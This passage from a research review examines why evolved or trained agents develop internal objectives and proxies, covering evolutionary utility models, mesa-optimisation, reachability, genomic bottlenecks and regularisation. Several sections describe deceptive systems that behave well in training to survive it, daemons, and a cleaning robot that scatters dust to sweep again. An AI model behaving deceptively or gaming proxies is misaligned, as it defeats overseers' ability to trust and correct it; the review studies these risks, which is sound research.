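Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue. The program could not calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so it searched a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by features such as the pieces left. Its designers wanted it to win, but it chose the moves that led to high scores. This kind of score is a proxy for winning, and it helps only because the search has to stop early.

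### What ancestors learned and what the individual can see

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain proxies by the different information available to selection and to the individual. Over many generations, selection can build in a taste for food because food has reliably helped ancestors to survive. It cannot build in knowledge of where today's food is, but the individual can see that, so the best choice uses both kinds of information.

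In their simplest example, an agent chooses a quantity x, which could be how much fat to eat. Its fitness is y = −(x − σ)², where σ is the ideal amount, which the agent does not know. Ancestral experience provides an estimate s of this amount, and the agent's own observation provides another estimate t. If λ is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience, the best choice is λs + (1 − λ)t. The agent does not know s, but selection can produce the best choice by giving it the utility

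U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)².

The second term is a taste for amounts near s. If s is 10, t is 6 and λ is 0.75, an agent that wants only offspring eats 6, its best estimate of the ideal amount. With the taste added, the agent minimises (x − 6)² + 3(x − 10)² and eats 9, which is what it would eat if it knew both estimates and cared only about offspring. A utility that differs from fitness therefore raises fitness, even though no other agent observes it.

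The taste is unnecessary if the agent already has the information from its ancestors' experience. It also disappears if the agent's own observation is far more precise, since λ is then close to 0. If ancestral experience is far more precise, λ is close to 1 and the agent eats 10 whatever it observes. A fixed rule to eat 10 would then produce the same behaviour without optimising, so even a tiny penalty on optimising would favour the rule. Between these extremes, both sources matter, and an agent that optimises needs a proxy.

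Rayo and Robson illustrate this with hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers. According to the paper, rivers are the greater danger overall. An inherited fear of large animals with fangs works well because there is rarely a good reason to approach one. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, so that decision is better left mostly to their judgement.

This account explains why an objective would differ from fitness, but not why there is an objective at all. Rayo and Robson point out that an automaton with the right response to every observation would behave just as well. They think such an automaton is unrealistic because it would need an immense list of responses, but they call this argument speculative. They also allow that evolution may have arrived at a utility by historical accident.

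Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, trace proxies to mistakes in judging risks. Their agent can eat or pass up a chance to eat. It survives with probability p if it eats and q if it does not, and it estimates both probabilities from its observations. It must interpret all its observations in the same way, even though some are less reliable than others. Survival has a utility of 1, and selection can add a utility for eating for its own sake.

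In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the agent's estimate of it is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best utility to assign to eating is then 1/3. These figures determine the chances of survival.

| Agent | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Wants only to survive | 50.0% |
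| Also gets a utility of 1/3 from eating | 52.5% |
| Wants only to survive and knows q | 55.6% |

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that for selection to add no utility of eating, the agent must be right on average in the cases where it believes the two options are equally safe. Only those cases matter, because a slight liking or dislike for an option doesn't change any other decision. Being right on average over all cases is not enough. In another of their examples, the agent's estimates of p and q are both correct on average, yet a slight dislike of the risky option still improves its survival.

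Better knowledge would remove the need for the taste, but may require a much more complex brain. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a liking for carrots can evolve through small adjustments, whereas built-in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be far harder to evolve. A complexity penalty can thus favour a proxy over the knowledge needed to pursue fitness directly. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, by contrast, the penalty can work against altruism because an egoist has less to store.

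Because the taste corrects mistakes, its strength need not match an action's value for fitness. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not also need to like courtship. The best taste can also depend on the options in view. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of hunting but poor information about the risk of a famine. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it can help such a hunter to feel bad about passing up a steak in front of it, but not about staying home from a hunt. The hunter then eats what is available without being pushed into dangerous hunts.

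These tastes raise fitness only while conditions stay much as they were when the tastes evolved. Rayo and Robson note that people in modern societies often give up expected offspring for other goods, and that birth rates fell as incomes rose.

### Learning what others want

New situations also arise when agents deal with each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite Robalino and Robson's *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2016) for the idea that one sophisticated strategy can be less demanding than many simple ones. In that model, every agent already has a utility that matches its own payoff, and agents differ in whether they work out what others want. The model therefore does not explain where objectives come from.

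In the simplest version, one player chooses between two actions, and then a second player does the same. The game can end in four ways, each with an outcome drawn at random from a growing pool. Players know how much they like each outcome but not how much the other player likes it. Naive players learn each game separately, while sophisticated players infer second movers' preferences from the outcomes they choose and use these to predict what they will do in new games.

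A pool of M outcomes allows M⁴ possible games but has only M(M − 1)/2 pairs of outcomes to rank. With 100 outcomes, there are 100 million games and 4,950 pairs. A new outcome joins the pool in each period, and players play about M^α games before the next one arrives, so a low α means a lot of novelty. If α is 2 and the pool has grown from one outcome to 100, players have played at most about 338,000 games, and nearly every game is still new to a naive player. But the latest outcome added only 99 pairs, and players have about 10,000 games in which to learn about them.

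Robalino and Robson prove that sophisticated players who make the best use of what they learn take over if α is between 1 and 3. If each player has A actions instead of two, the condition is

1 < α < A² − 1.

If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for either kind of player to keep up, and the result depends on what players do when they haven't learned enough. If α is above A² − 1, naive players in at least one role have usually seen the game before and may do just as well as sophisticated ones. Between these values, sophisticated players win even if each game carries a penalty for their extra thinking, as long as the penalty is small enough. Outside this range, such a penalty might give naive players the advantage. Robalino and Robson add that a penalty on memory would probably favour sophisticated players, because they remember pairs of outcomes while naive players must remember whole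 games.

### Rewards for limited learners

Computer scientists found similar reasons for proxies in artificial agents. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguished the reward an agent learns from and the score its designer uses to judge it. The score corresponds to fitness. The paper showed that even in simple problems, many internal rewards lead to a higher score than using the score itself as the reward.

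Sorg, Singh and Lewis then developed this into the *optimal reward problem*, the search for the internal reward that works best for a particular agent. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that an agent with limited reasoning may do badly if it tries to maximise the designer's reward, and that a different reward can make up for this. Suppose food lies ten steps down a corridor and an agent can plan only three steps ahead. If it is rewarded only for food, every move looks equally good at the start. If it is also rewarded for visiting new places, it will tend to move down the corridor and find the food. An agent that could plan ten steps ahead would not need the extra reward.

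The designers built these agents to maximise a reward, so the results concern only which objective works best. They suggest that a proxy can become more useful if a complexity penalty limits how far an agent can plan. Finding a good internal reward also takes computation, and later work on the optimal reward problem considered when that computation would be better used for planning.

More recent work lets rewards evolve or change during training. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), simulated agents inherit slightly altered reward functions from their parents and learn to maximise them during their lives. They reproduce, and die of hunger or old age, without a central program selecting which ones reproduce. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adapts the reward to the learner's current behaviour. In one example, the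 learner starts by choosing among its actions at random, and the reward penalises only the worst one. Once the learner has dropped that action, the reward also penalises the second worst, and so on. The second-worst action therefore gets the same reward as the best at first, even though the designer considers it worse.

### Heuristics in place of a utility

Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson compares utility maximisers only with automata that have a preset response to everything. Many psychologists favour a third possibility, that the mind consists of specialised mechanisms and simple rules of thumb, each suited to a problem our ancestors met repeatedly. Such rules can respond flexibly to circumstances without a general ability to compare options. They also save computation and may make fewer mistakes on familiar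 problems.

A forager like the one Robson and Robalino describe shows why this objection is serious. Suppose it can look for meat, nuts or berries in any of three places, and each food is either plentiful or scarce in each place. That makes 2⁹, or 512, situations. An automaton with a separate response for each would need 512 entries, while a utility needs only three values, one for each food. If meat is worth 6, nuts 3 and berries 1, and the chance of finding a food is 0.8 where it is plentiful and 0.2 where it is scarce, the forager can multiply each food's value by the chance of finding it in each place and choose the option with the highest result.

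But a simple three-step rule makes the same choice as the utility in all 512 situations: look for meat where it is plentiful, otherwise for nuts where they are plentiful, and otherwise for meat anywhere. The rule needs no multiplication, so a complexity penalty could easily favour it over the utility.

Vromen also questions how Robson counts the resources each mechanism needs. Robson assumes, without giving an independent reason, that an automaton needs a response for every pair of foods. He treats the resources needed to compare utilities as fixed, although the brain has to make a new comparison for every choice. Vromen adds that the rule for the bandit problem requires a good memory. An animal that remembers only its last result might stay after a good result and switch after a bad one, and so never settle on the better option, even with the right utility. On this view, Robson has explained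 the value of being able to learn and reason, not the origin of utilities.

The objection to counting pairs is only partly convincing. An animal could store a ranked list of foods instead of every pair and take whichever food ranks higher, but such a list is already a simple utility. The list also becomes long when choices depend on several things. With three foods, ten levels of abundance and ten distances, the forager would have to rank 300 combinations, while a utility needs only one value for each food and one for effort. A few rules of thumb might still come close to the best choice.

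The best reply to Vromen is that rules of thumb fit the problems that shaped them, while the arguments for a utility function concern new problems. For example, if the chance of getting nuts rises to 0.95 and the chance of getting meat is 0.45, nuts are slightly better, but the three-step rule does not cover this case. Vromen accepts that a general problem-solver could be worth its extra computation if problems were massively novel. The evolutionary psychologists he draws on doubt that humans ever evolved one, because most of the problems human ancestors faced kept recurring. The dispute is therefore partly about how much novelty there was, and Robson assumes novelty in his models without measuring it.

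Vromen is right that Robson's theorem does not show that the brain represents a utility. Under the theorem, an agent that chooses optimally in every bandit problem must choose *as if* it had the right utility, which an agent without an internal objective could in principle do. Robson and Robalino now rely on neuroscience instead, and argue that utility is measurable brain activity that drives choices. Besides the recordings from monkeys, Robson cites a card game in which people with damage to part of the frontal lobes kept choosing from losing decks even after they understood why this was a mistake. They also lacked the bodily signs of unease that other players showed before choosing those decks. This suggests that feelings about outcomes help to cause choices, but not that one general utility covers every kind of choice.

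## The argument that compression favours an internal objective

Robson's forager saves room by storing one value per food instead of a response to every pair of foods. Hubinger and colleagues argue similarly that training tends to select the simpler of two policies that score equally well. When a task requires a complicated policy, a search procedure combined with an objective is a short way to specify it, because the system can work out the details as it runs. Training on such tasks should therefore tend to produce systems that search for good options according to an internal objective.

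Simplicity here means a short *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a policy down. Hubinger and colleagues offer the argument as a hypothesis, mainly about systems more advanced than those of 2019, and each step is open to dispute.

### A single maze

Their simplest example is a system that must output a path through one particular maze. It could store a list of every turn. If the maze has 1,000 forks with two branches each, the list takes 1,000 bits. A program that finds a path through any maze it is given might take, say, 500 bits. If training favours short policies strongly enough, it will produce the general maze-solver, even though the system was trained on only one maze. If the maze had only 100 forks, the list would be shorter than the program.

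In the evolutionary model, the fixed rule always had the advantage when there was only one game, but it had to store only one action. A single task can also involve a thousand decisions, and a list of actions for all of them would be long. Hubinger and colleagues give chess and Go as larger examples. Both have vast numbers of positions, but the same strategy of looking ahead and judging the results works in all of them. In contrast, a classifier trained on random labels can't replace its list with a shorter rule, because the labels follow no pattern.

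Search saves storage when the details come from outside the system. The maze example works only because the system can see the maze. If it had to store a map to search, the map would take up about as much room as the route or more, because the route can be worked out from the map.

### Spreading training over many situations

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason for internal search that does not depend on description length. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so 10 bits single out one policy in 1,024. Training can spend f(x) of these bits on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the N situations. The total for each situation is then

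(P − f(x))/N + x.

x is not divided by N, because the system can apply all of its search to whatever situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the value of x that gives the highest total, provided that f(x) is no larger than P.

They leave f open. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x², the best x is N/20, up to a maximum of 10.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation without search | With search |
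|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 100.25 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Search hardly changes the total with ten situations but doubles it with two hundred, in which case all of the training goes into building the search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that training separate systems on narrow tasks would make internal optimisers less likely.

N plays much the same role as the number of games in the evolutionary model, since in both cases an agent acquires a general ability once and uses it everywhere. But more games did not always favour the utility in the evolutionary model, because a list could use one action for several similar games. The toy model rules this out by assuming that every situation needs its own policy.

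It also assumes that extra bits are always useful. When N is at most 200, search adds N/40 bits per situation regardless of the amount of training, but some tasks need only a few bits. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and a system that already has those rules gains nothing by searching.

### Getting to a search procedure by small steps

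The choice of f matters too. With f(x) = 10x², the first bit of search takes almost no training, which seems unlikely for a procedure with several parts that must work together. If the procedure instead needs 400 bits of training before it does anything, then f(x) = 400 + 10x², and search is worthwhile only if there are more than about 126 situations.

Even when search is worthwhile, training may not find it. With 200 situations, the best total is now 7.7 bits, compared with 5 without search. But using the first 400 bits lowers the total from 5 to 3, and the total does not return to 5 until the system can do 2.25 bits of searching. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never get past such a drop.

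Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of *reachability*. They expect larger and more flexible networks to reach a search procedure more easily. They also suggest that training on human behaviour could help. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts people may need to represent how someone chooses among options, and could then use the same machinery to make its own choices. In the toy model, this would lower the initial 400 bits.

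### Rules of thumb that are shorter still

A search procedure may be shorter than a list of responses but longer than a good rule of thumb. In a maze whose walls all connect, anyone who enters from outside and keeps one hand on the wall will reach the exit. This rule wastes steps in dead ends, but it is very short and doesn't require comparing routes. Vromen's objection to Robson and the formula that imitates altruists both relied on rules of this kind.

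Recent work on automated planning has found such rules for problems that look as if they need search. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026), the learned policy for Blocksworld, a standard problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, has five rules that refer to five features of the situation. It came with proofs of correctness for 360 learning tasks. The policy for a ferry problem has six rules, and the one for a floor-painting problem has eleven. None of these three policies contains search steps, but the learned policies for some other problems include steps that choose among alternatives and explore them.

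Counting rules understates the length of these policies, because each feature also needs a definition. Five rules for stacking blocks are also useless for running a ferry, while a general planner can handle both if given a description of each problem. Whether search is shorter therefore depends on how many kinds of problem one system has to solve.

### Short programs can be slow

A short program can take a very long time to run. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives the extreme example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably one of the shortest sorting programs, but sorting ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

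According to the essay, there is little reason to expect gradient descent to select such programs. Engineers fix a network's size and number of steps in advance, and training optimises the parameters within those limits. A shorter description brings no advantage if the network still uses all its parameters. Searching also takes up steps and memory that the network could have used for better heuristics. Training might therefore produce a large collection of heuristics instead. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes.

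The essay criticises an earlier version of the compression argument by John Wentworth, who replied that search need not mean trying huge numbers of options. A general problem-solver can break a problem into parts, look for analogies and use heuristics that work in many domains, all of which save a lot of computation. The disagreement is partly about what counts as search. The essay's author counts a procedure as search only to the extent that it evaluates many candidates, and so would not call human problem-solving very search-like.

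The number of candidates a system compares matters less to whether it has an internal objective. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a system has an objective if it compares even three plans by a criterion it represents internally. The essay also allows that gradient descent might favour goal-directed control, as in a thermostat that compares the actual temperature with a target. So its objection is stronger against exhaustive search than against internal objectives.

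The limit on steps is also less strict for systems that can store intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour internal search for this reason, and mention recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering gets extra steps in a similar way.

### Penalising length and penalising time

The list of turns is longer than the maze-solver but gives an answer faster, because the maze-solver has to work out the path. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conjecture that penalising description length favours internal optimisers and that penalising running time disfavours them. With a time penalty, it is better to do the work during training and store the results. The two penalties roughly correspond to the per-parameter penalty and the penalty for optimising in the evolutionary model, which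 also had opposite effects.

They also make the sharper conjecture that, among the *Boolean circuits* that solve a problem, neither the one with the fewest gates nor the one with the fewest layers can be an internal optimiser. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates. Each gate computes once, so a circuit with fewer gates does less computation, and a circuit with fewer layers finishes sooner.

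Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, had asked a related question about daemons, his term for systems with their own goals that predict well because they have worked out that doing so serves those goals. A daemon might stop predicting well when circumstances change. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a daemon. If a daemon reasons at length to decide whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well.

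This is hard to prove, because the reasoning may be so entangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could remove it. Christiano did not think the answer would matter much in itself, since nearly all realistic training also favours simplicity. He hoped working on the question would lead to better concepts for harder problems.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that even the smallest circuit may be unsafe if it has to handle many tasks. A *deceptive* system behaves well in training because this leads training to keep it, and may behave differently later. The argument runs as follows:

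1. Suppose there is a family of tasks, such as "classify this image using these examples", for which the fastest method is to train a model on the spot and then run it.
2. Suppose that for one of these tasks, the training produces a deceptive model.
3. Combine the whole family into one large task. The smallest circuit for it has to use the same training method, so it produces the deceptive model when that one task comes up.

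The penalty on computation applies to the whole circuit. It makes the training method fast but does not make that method search for fast models, so any protection that speed offers is lost at the second stage.

A commenter objected that the smallest circuit might store a good policy for every task and skip the training. Hubinger replied that stored policies take up more room with every task, while a learning procedure stays the same size, so a circuit that learns is smaller once there are enough tasks. The evolutionary model relies on the same reasoning, and both ignore the possibility that good heuristics could cover many tasks without learning. Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It would work for any property of a circuit, and shows that if a smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property, then so does a smallest circuit for some single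 task. The proof leaves open whether steps 1 and 2 hold for any real set of tasks, but if they do, a penalty on computation cannot guarantee safety.

### Why the objective may be a proxy

In a separate argument, Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if a system has an internal objective, that objective is likely to be a proxy for the selection criterion. Many objectives lead to good performance in training and only one of them is the selection criterion, so the shortest is likely to be one of the others. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It would clean well in training, but if it later had the chance, it would scatter the dust so that it could sweep again.

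How briefly an objective can be specified depends on what the agent can observe. Early humans couldn't learn about DNA, so evolution would have had to build in a model of it to make them care about their genes. Pain and the taste of food reach the brain through the senses, so a preference about them takes far less to specify.

More data can overcome a preference for a shorter objective, but only if that objective sometimes leads to mistakes in training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as compressing data in two parts, the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. On this account, the amount of training data affects which features a network prefers. Suppose a proxy takes 20 bits to write down and is wrong one time in a hundred, while the correct criterion takes 100 bits and is always right. Recording the proxy's mistakes takes about 0.08 bits per example,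 so after about 1,000 examples the correct criterion gives the shorter total description. But if every door in training is red, "reach something red" never makes a mistake, and more data of the same kind will not favour "reach a door".

A proxy is not always shorter than the selection criterion. A chess program needs the rules of the game anyway, and they define winning, so Deep Blue's method for scoring positions made the program longer. If a varied environment calls for a different proxy in each situation, one correct objective may be shorter than all the proxies together.

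A penalty on running time favours proxies more consistently. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should not stub its toe, it would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain avoids this computation. They conclude that a time penalty makes internal optimisers less likely, but makes any that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy.

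Gradual training may also favour proxies at first, because a robot has to know how its movements affect the floor before it can benefit from knowing how swept floors relate to what its designers reward. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system may therefore become good at pursuing proxies early on and acquire the right objective only later, if at all.

### The narrow channel of the genome

Humans are the standard example of an optimiser produced by selection, but evolution had to compress brains in a way that training does not. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the human genome, which holds about 10⁹ bits, with a list of the connections in the human cortex, which would take at least 10¹⁵. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection and has to contain rules for growing them. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302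 neurons, and its genome, which holds about 200 million bits, has room for a full list of their connections, which would take somewhat more than 90,000.

Training adjusts each of a network's weights directly, without such a channel. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this difference and think that the narrow channel may have favoured optimisers in evolution. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that this difference makes human evolution weak evidence about gradient descent. Both accept that some future training methods might have a similar bottleneck.

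Shuvaev and colleagues built one artificially by training a small network to generate the weights of a larger network, given only labels for the two neurons that each weight connects. With about 2,000 parameters, the small network generated a network of 600,000 that recognised 94 per cent of handwritten digits without further training, compared with about 98 per cent for ordinary training. When they compressed the weights more than a thousandfold, accuracy was still 79 per cent.

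They had hoped that compression would keep what is general and discard the rest. But the compressed digit network, used as a starting point for recognising clothes, learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. A deeper network trained on photographs did somewhat better. Its first two layers, passed through the bottleneck, helped with learning to read house numbers, while its last two made learning worse. So the bottleneck sometimes preserved useful general features, but compression alone did not produce a general method.

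In later experiments, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained networks with memory to track patterns in a stream of binary digits, adding a module whenever the network mastered the current pattern length. The number of parameters grew with every module when they trained the connections between modules directly, but stayed almost constant when a small network generated those connections. The generated connections were also more similar across modules, and in networks with small modules they withstood random changes better.

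A bottleneck can also make training harder. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) studied agents whose connections change during their lives according to learned rules. They limited the number of different rules, expecting this to help the agents adapt to new conditions, but the agents performed poorly. They blame the difficulty of learning the rules and assigning them to connections at the same time. They mention parallel research that succeeded by merging similar rules afterwards, which suggests that good compact solutions existed but training had failed to reach them.

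These experiments measured performance and compressibility, and did not test whether the networks had acquired a search procedure or an objective. The networks would hardly have needed either to recognise digits or remember the last few bits.

### What capable agents must contain

If we could prove mathematically that capable agents must have a particular structure, we would not need to guess what training favours. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) asks when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure. The project did not produce a theorem. An obvious obstacle is that a lookup table can imitate any agent over a limited set of situations.

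Harwood (2025) explains in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* that even an efficiently encoded table grows with the number of entries, so a program that computes the answers is eventually shorter. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a related result without penalising length. It models a policy as a finite automaton and lets the environment keep growing. A table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on a default action, so its performance grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes this action. An automaton that does better than every such single-action policy must contain at least two loops, which let it treat infinitely many inputs alike. This excludes tables but not simple rules, since an automaton that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 also has two such loops. The post describes the result as a long way from showing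 that a policy is an agent.

Researchers have proved more about *world models*, meaning knowledge of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reconstruct an agent's world model using only its choices, provided the agent can pursue many different goals, including long sequences of subgoals.

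Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve by pressing the button 100 times and seeing the door open either at most k times or more than k times. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first move. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards, we can infer a probability of about 0.3 from its choices.

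The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and the sequences get longer. If an agent's chance of success is always at least 90 per cent of the best possible, for sequences of up to 100 subgoals, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 0.075 of the true value for a transition with probability 0.5. With 1,000 subgoals, the error is at most 0.024. When Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

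They also prove that an agent needs no world model if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action. This fits the argument, since such an agent has no long plan to compress.

The original theorem applies to agents that never act at random and can see the whole state of the environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a set of tests. For example, if one bet succeeds three times in four and the other one time in four, an agent that falls 2 per cent short of the best possible result can choose the worse bet at most 3 per cent of the time. Nayebi also shows that an agent that cannot see the full state must remember whatever it needs to tell such bets apart. *What Must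 Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also studies what an agent's memory must contain when it has to infer its circumstances from its history. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that the tasks never test.

None of this shows that capable agents have their own objectives. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the agent is given its goal, so the theorem is about what it must know to pursue goals set by others. They also point out that the agent doesn't have to use its world model for planning. A huge table listing the best action for every combination of history and goal would contain a world model in their sense, because the same probabilities could be worked out from its entries.

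To rule out such a table, we need to know how long the alternatives are. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions whose transition probabilities could have been anything beforehand. They prove that the best policy for a single reward contains exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. A list with one action for each state is also n log m bits long, so on average the policy can't be written any shorter.

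With 10 states and 4 actions, the list for one goal takes 20 bits. A planner would need 360 transition probabilities, which take 2,880 bits at 8 bits each. A planner that has to store its world model therefore saves space only if it serves more than 144 goals, and somewhat more than that once we count the planning procedure itself. The threshold is lower if the environment is regular enough to describe briefly, or if the agent can see what it needs, as it could in the maze.

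## What a penalty on a network's parameters charges for

DiGiovanni and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that reinforcement learning agents that train together may develop altruism or spite. Their reasons are that developers commonly penalise policies for their complexity and that neural networks seem to favour simple functions even without a penalty. The suggestion holds only as far as training satisfies the assumptions of their model. In the model, agents lose fitness for every separate number they store and a little more for optimising, each strategy incurs its full penalty, and agents know each other's utility functions. Neural network training departs from all of these assumptions to some degree.

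### Penalties on size and limits on number

Ordinary training has no direct counterpart to the per-parameter penalty, because engineers fix the number of parameters in advance. They more often penalise the size of the parameters. Most parameters are *weights*, which set how strongly one unit of a network affects another. *Weight decay*, also called an L2 penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Its push towards zero weakens as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights in use. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. It pushes equally hard on small and large weights, so it drives many of them to exactly zero.

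If two inputs always have the same value and the output should be twice that value, the network can put a weight of 2 on one input or a weight of 1 on each.

| Penalty | One weight of 2 | Two weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights in use | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | 4 | 2 |

Here weight decay favours the solution that uses more weights, which is the opposite of what ε_P would do.

Other methods set a limit instead of a penalty. Pruning removes weights, often the smallest ones, from a trained network. Distillation trains one network, often a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of another. Low-rank fine-tuning restricts how further training can change a large model.

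If a network has room for both a list of responses and a planner, a limit on its parameters favours neither. Storage matters only once the network is so full that learning one thing means losing another. The penalty for storing a response is then the performance lost on other tasks, which depends on what those tasks are, whereas ε_P is the same for every action.

### Penalising information

Small weights can hold a lot of information. The L2 penalty on a weight of 0.02234 is about a twentieth of the penalty on a weight of 0.1, even though 0.02234 has more digits. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that a network could in principle store a whole text in the digits of a single weight. Instead of using an L2 penalty, they minimise |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network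 and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the training data using the network's predictions. They write weights as fractions, so 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) takes more bits than 0.1 (1/10).

The comparison of penalties began with networks that already solved a task perfectly. A search then mutated these networks and kept those that scored best under a given penalty. Under a good penalty, the search should keep the perfect network or find a shorter one that works as well. The table gives the results for predicting strings of matched parentheses and sentences from a tiny fragment of English. The error columns show how far the test loss exceeded the lowest possible value.

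| Penalty | Parentheses: bits | Error | English: bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 113 | 0% | 870 | 0% |
| Description length | 113 | 0.1% | 414 | 2.0% |
| L1 | 753 | 7.5% | 1,215 | 12.6% |
| L2 | 1,140 | 10.7% | 1,330 | 21.0% |
| None, except a limit on length | 353 | 15.1% | 2,625 | 39.4% |

The differences were much smaller when the search could change only the weights. The error on parentheses was then 1.1 per cent with L1, 1.2 per cent with L2 and 0.1 per cent with the description-length penalty. Much of the benefit in the table therefore came from stopping the search from adding units and connections. Ordinary training cannot add them anyway.

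Standard training by gradient descent cannot directly use this penalty, which is the one most like ε_P. The length of a fraction jumps as the weight changes, so there is no slope to follow. When Abudy and colleagues trained perfect networks by gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty, the networks drifted away from the perfect solution.

### A bias towards smooth functions

DiGiovanni and colleagues' second reason, the bias towards simple functions, does not depend on an explicit penalty, but the bias is not universal. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured a network's complexity by following its output along straight lines between training examples and adding up every rise and fall. By this measure, a function is simple if its output changes little as its input changes.

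Earlier work had traced the bias largely to the ReLU, a common component that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Teney and colleagues used training to find a replacement suited to each dataset. The replacements improved image classification only a little, and some closely resembled components already in wide use. They helped when the network had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten labels, and the more accurate networks on this task computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets in table form, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the replacements closed the gap.

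A function can have a short description without being smooth. The rule "go left on odd-numbered squares and right on even-numbered ones" is short, but its output flips at every square. A planner's output can also change abruptly, since closing a single door can change the entire best route. A bias towards smooth functions might therefore disfavour a planner even if the planner has a short description.

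### How precisely the parameters must be set

The *local learning coefficient* measures a trained network's effective complexity by how precisely its parameters have to be set. Take all the settings near a solution whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. (The exact formula also has a logarithmic factor.)

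For example, suppose a network has two parameters, and w₁ and w₂ are their distances from the solution. The table shows three ways the loss might rise, and roughly how many bits it takes to specify the parameters closely enough if ε is 1/1,024.

| Rise in loss | λ | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 10 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 5 |
| w₁⁴ | 1/4 | 2.5 |

In the first case, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε. In the second, w₂ has no effect on the loss, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. In the third, even w₁ can be some distance from its best value before the loss rises much. The raw parameter count is two in all three cases. If d parameters all affect the loss as they do in the first case, λ is d/2, and redundancy lowers it. λ also differs between solutions that the same network can learn, and it can change during training.

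*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the coefficient to description length. It proves that if some setting of the network matches the source of the data exactly, n examples can be encoded by sending a network and then the data, in about λ log n more than the shortest possible length. The paper also tests the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, by rounding their weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, models with a higher estimated coefficient needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear. The estimates are sensitive to how researchers set up the calculation, and the true values for large models are unknown.

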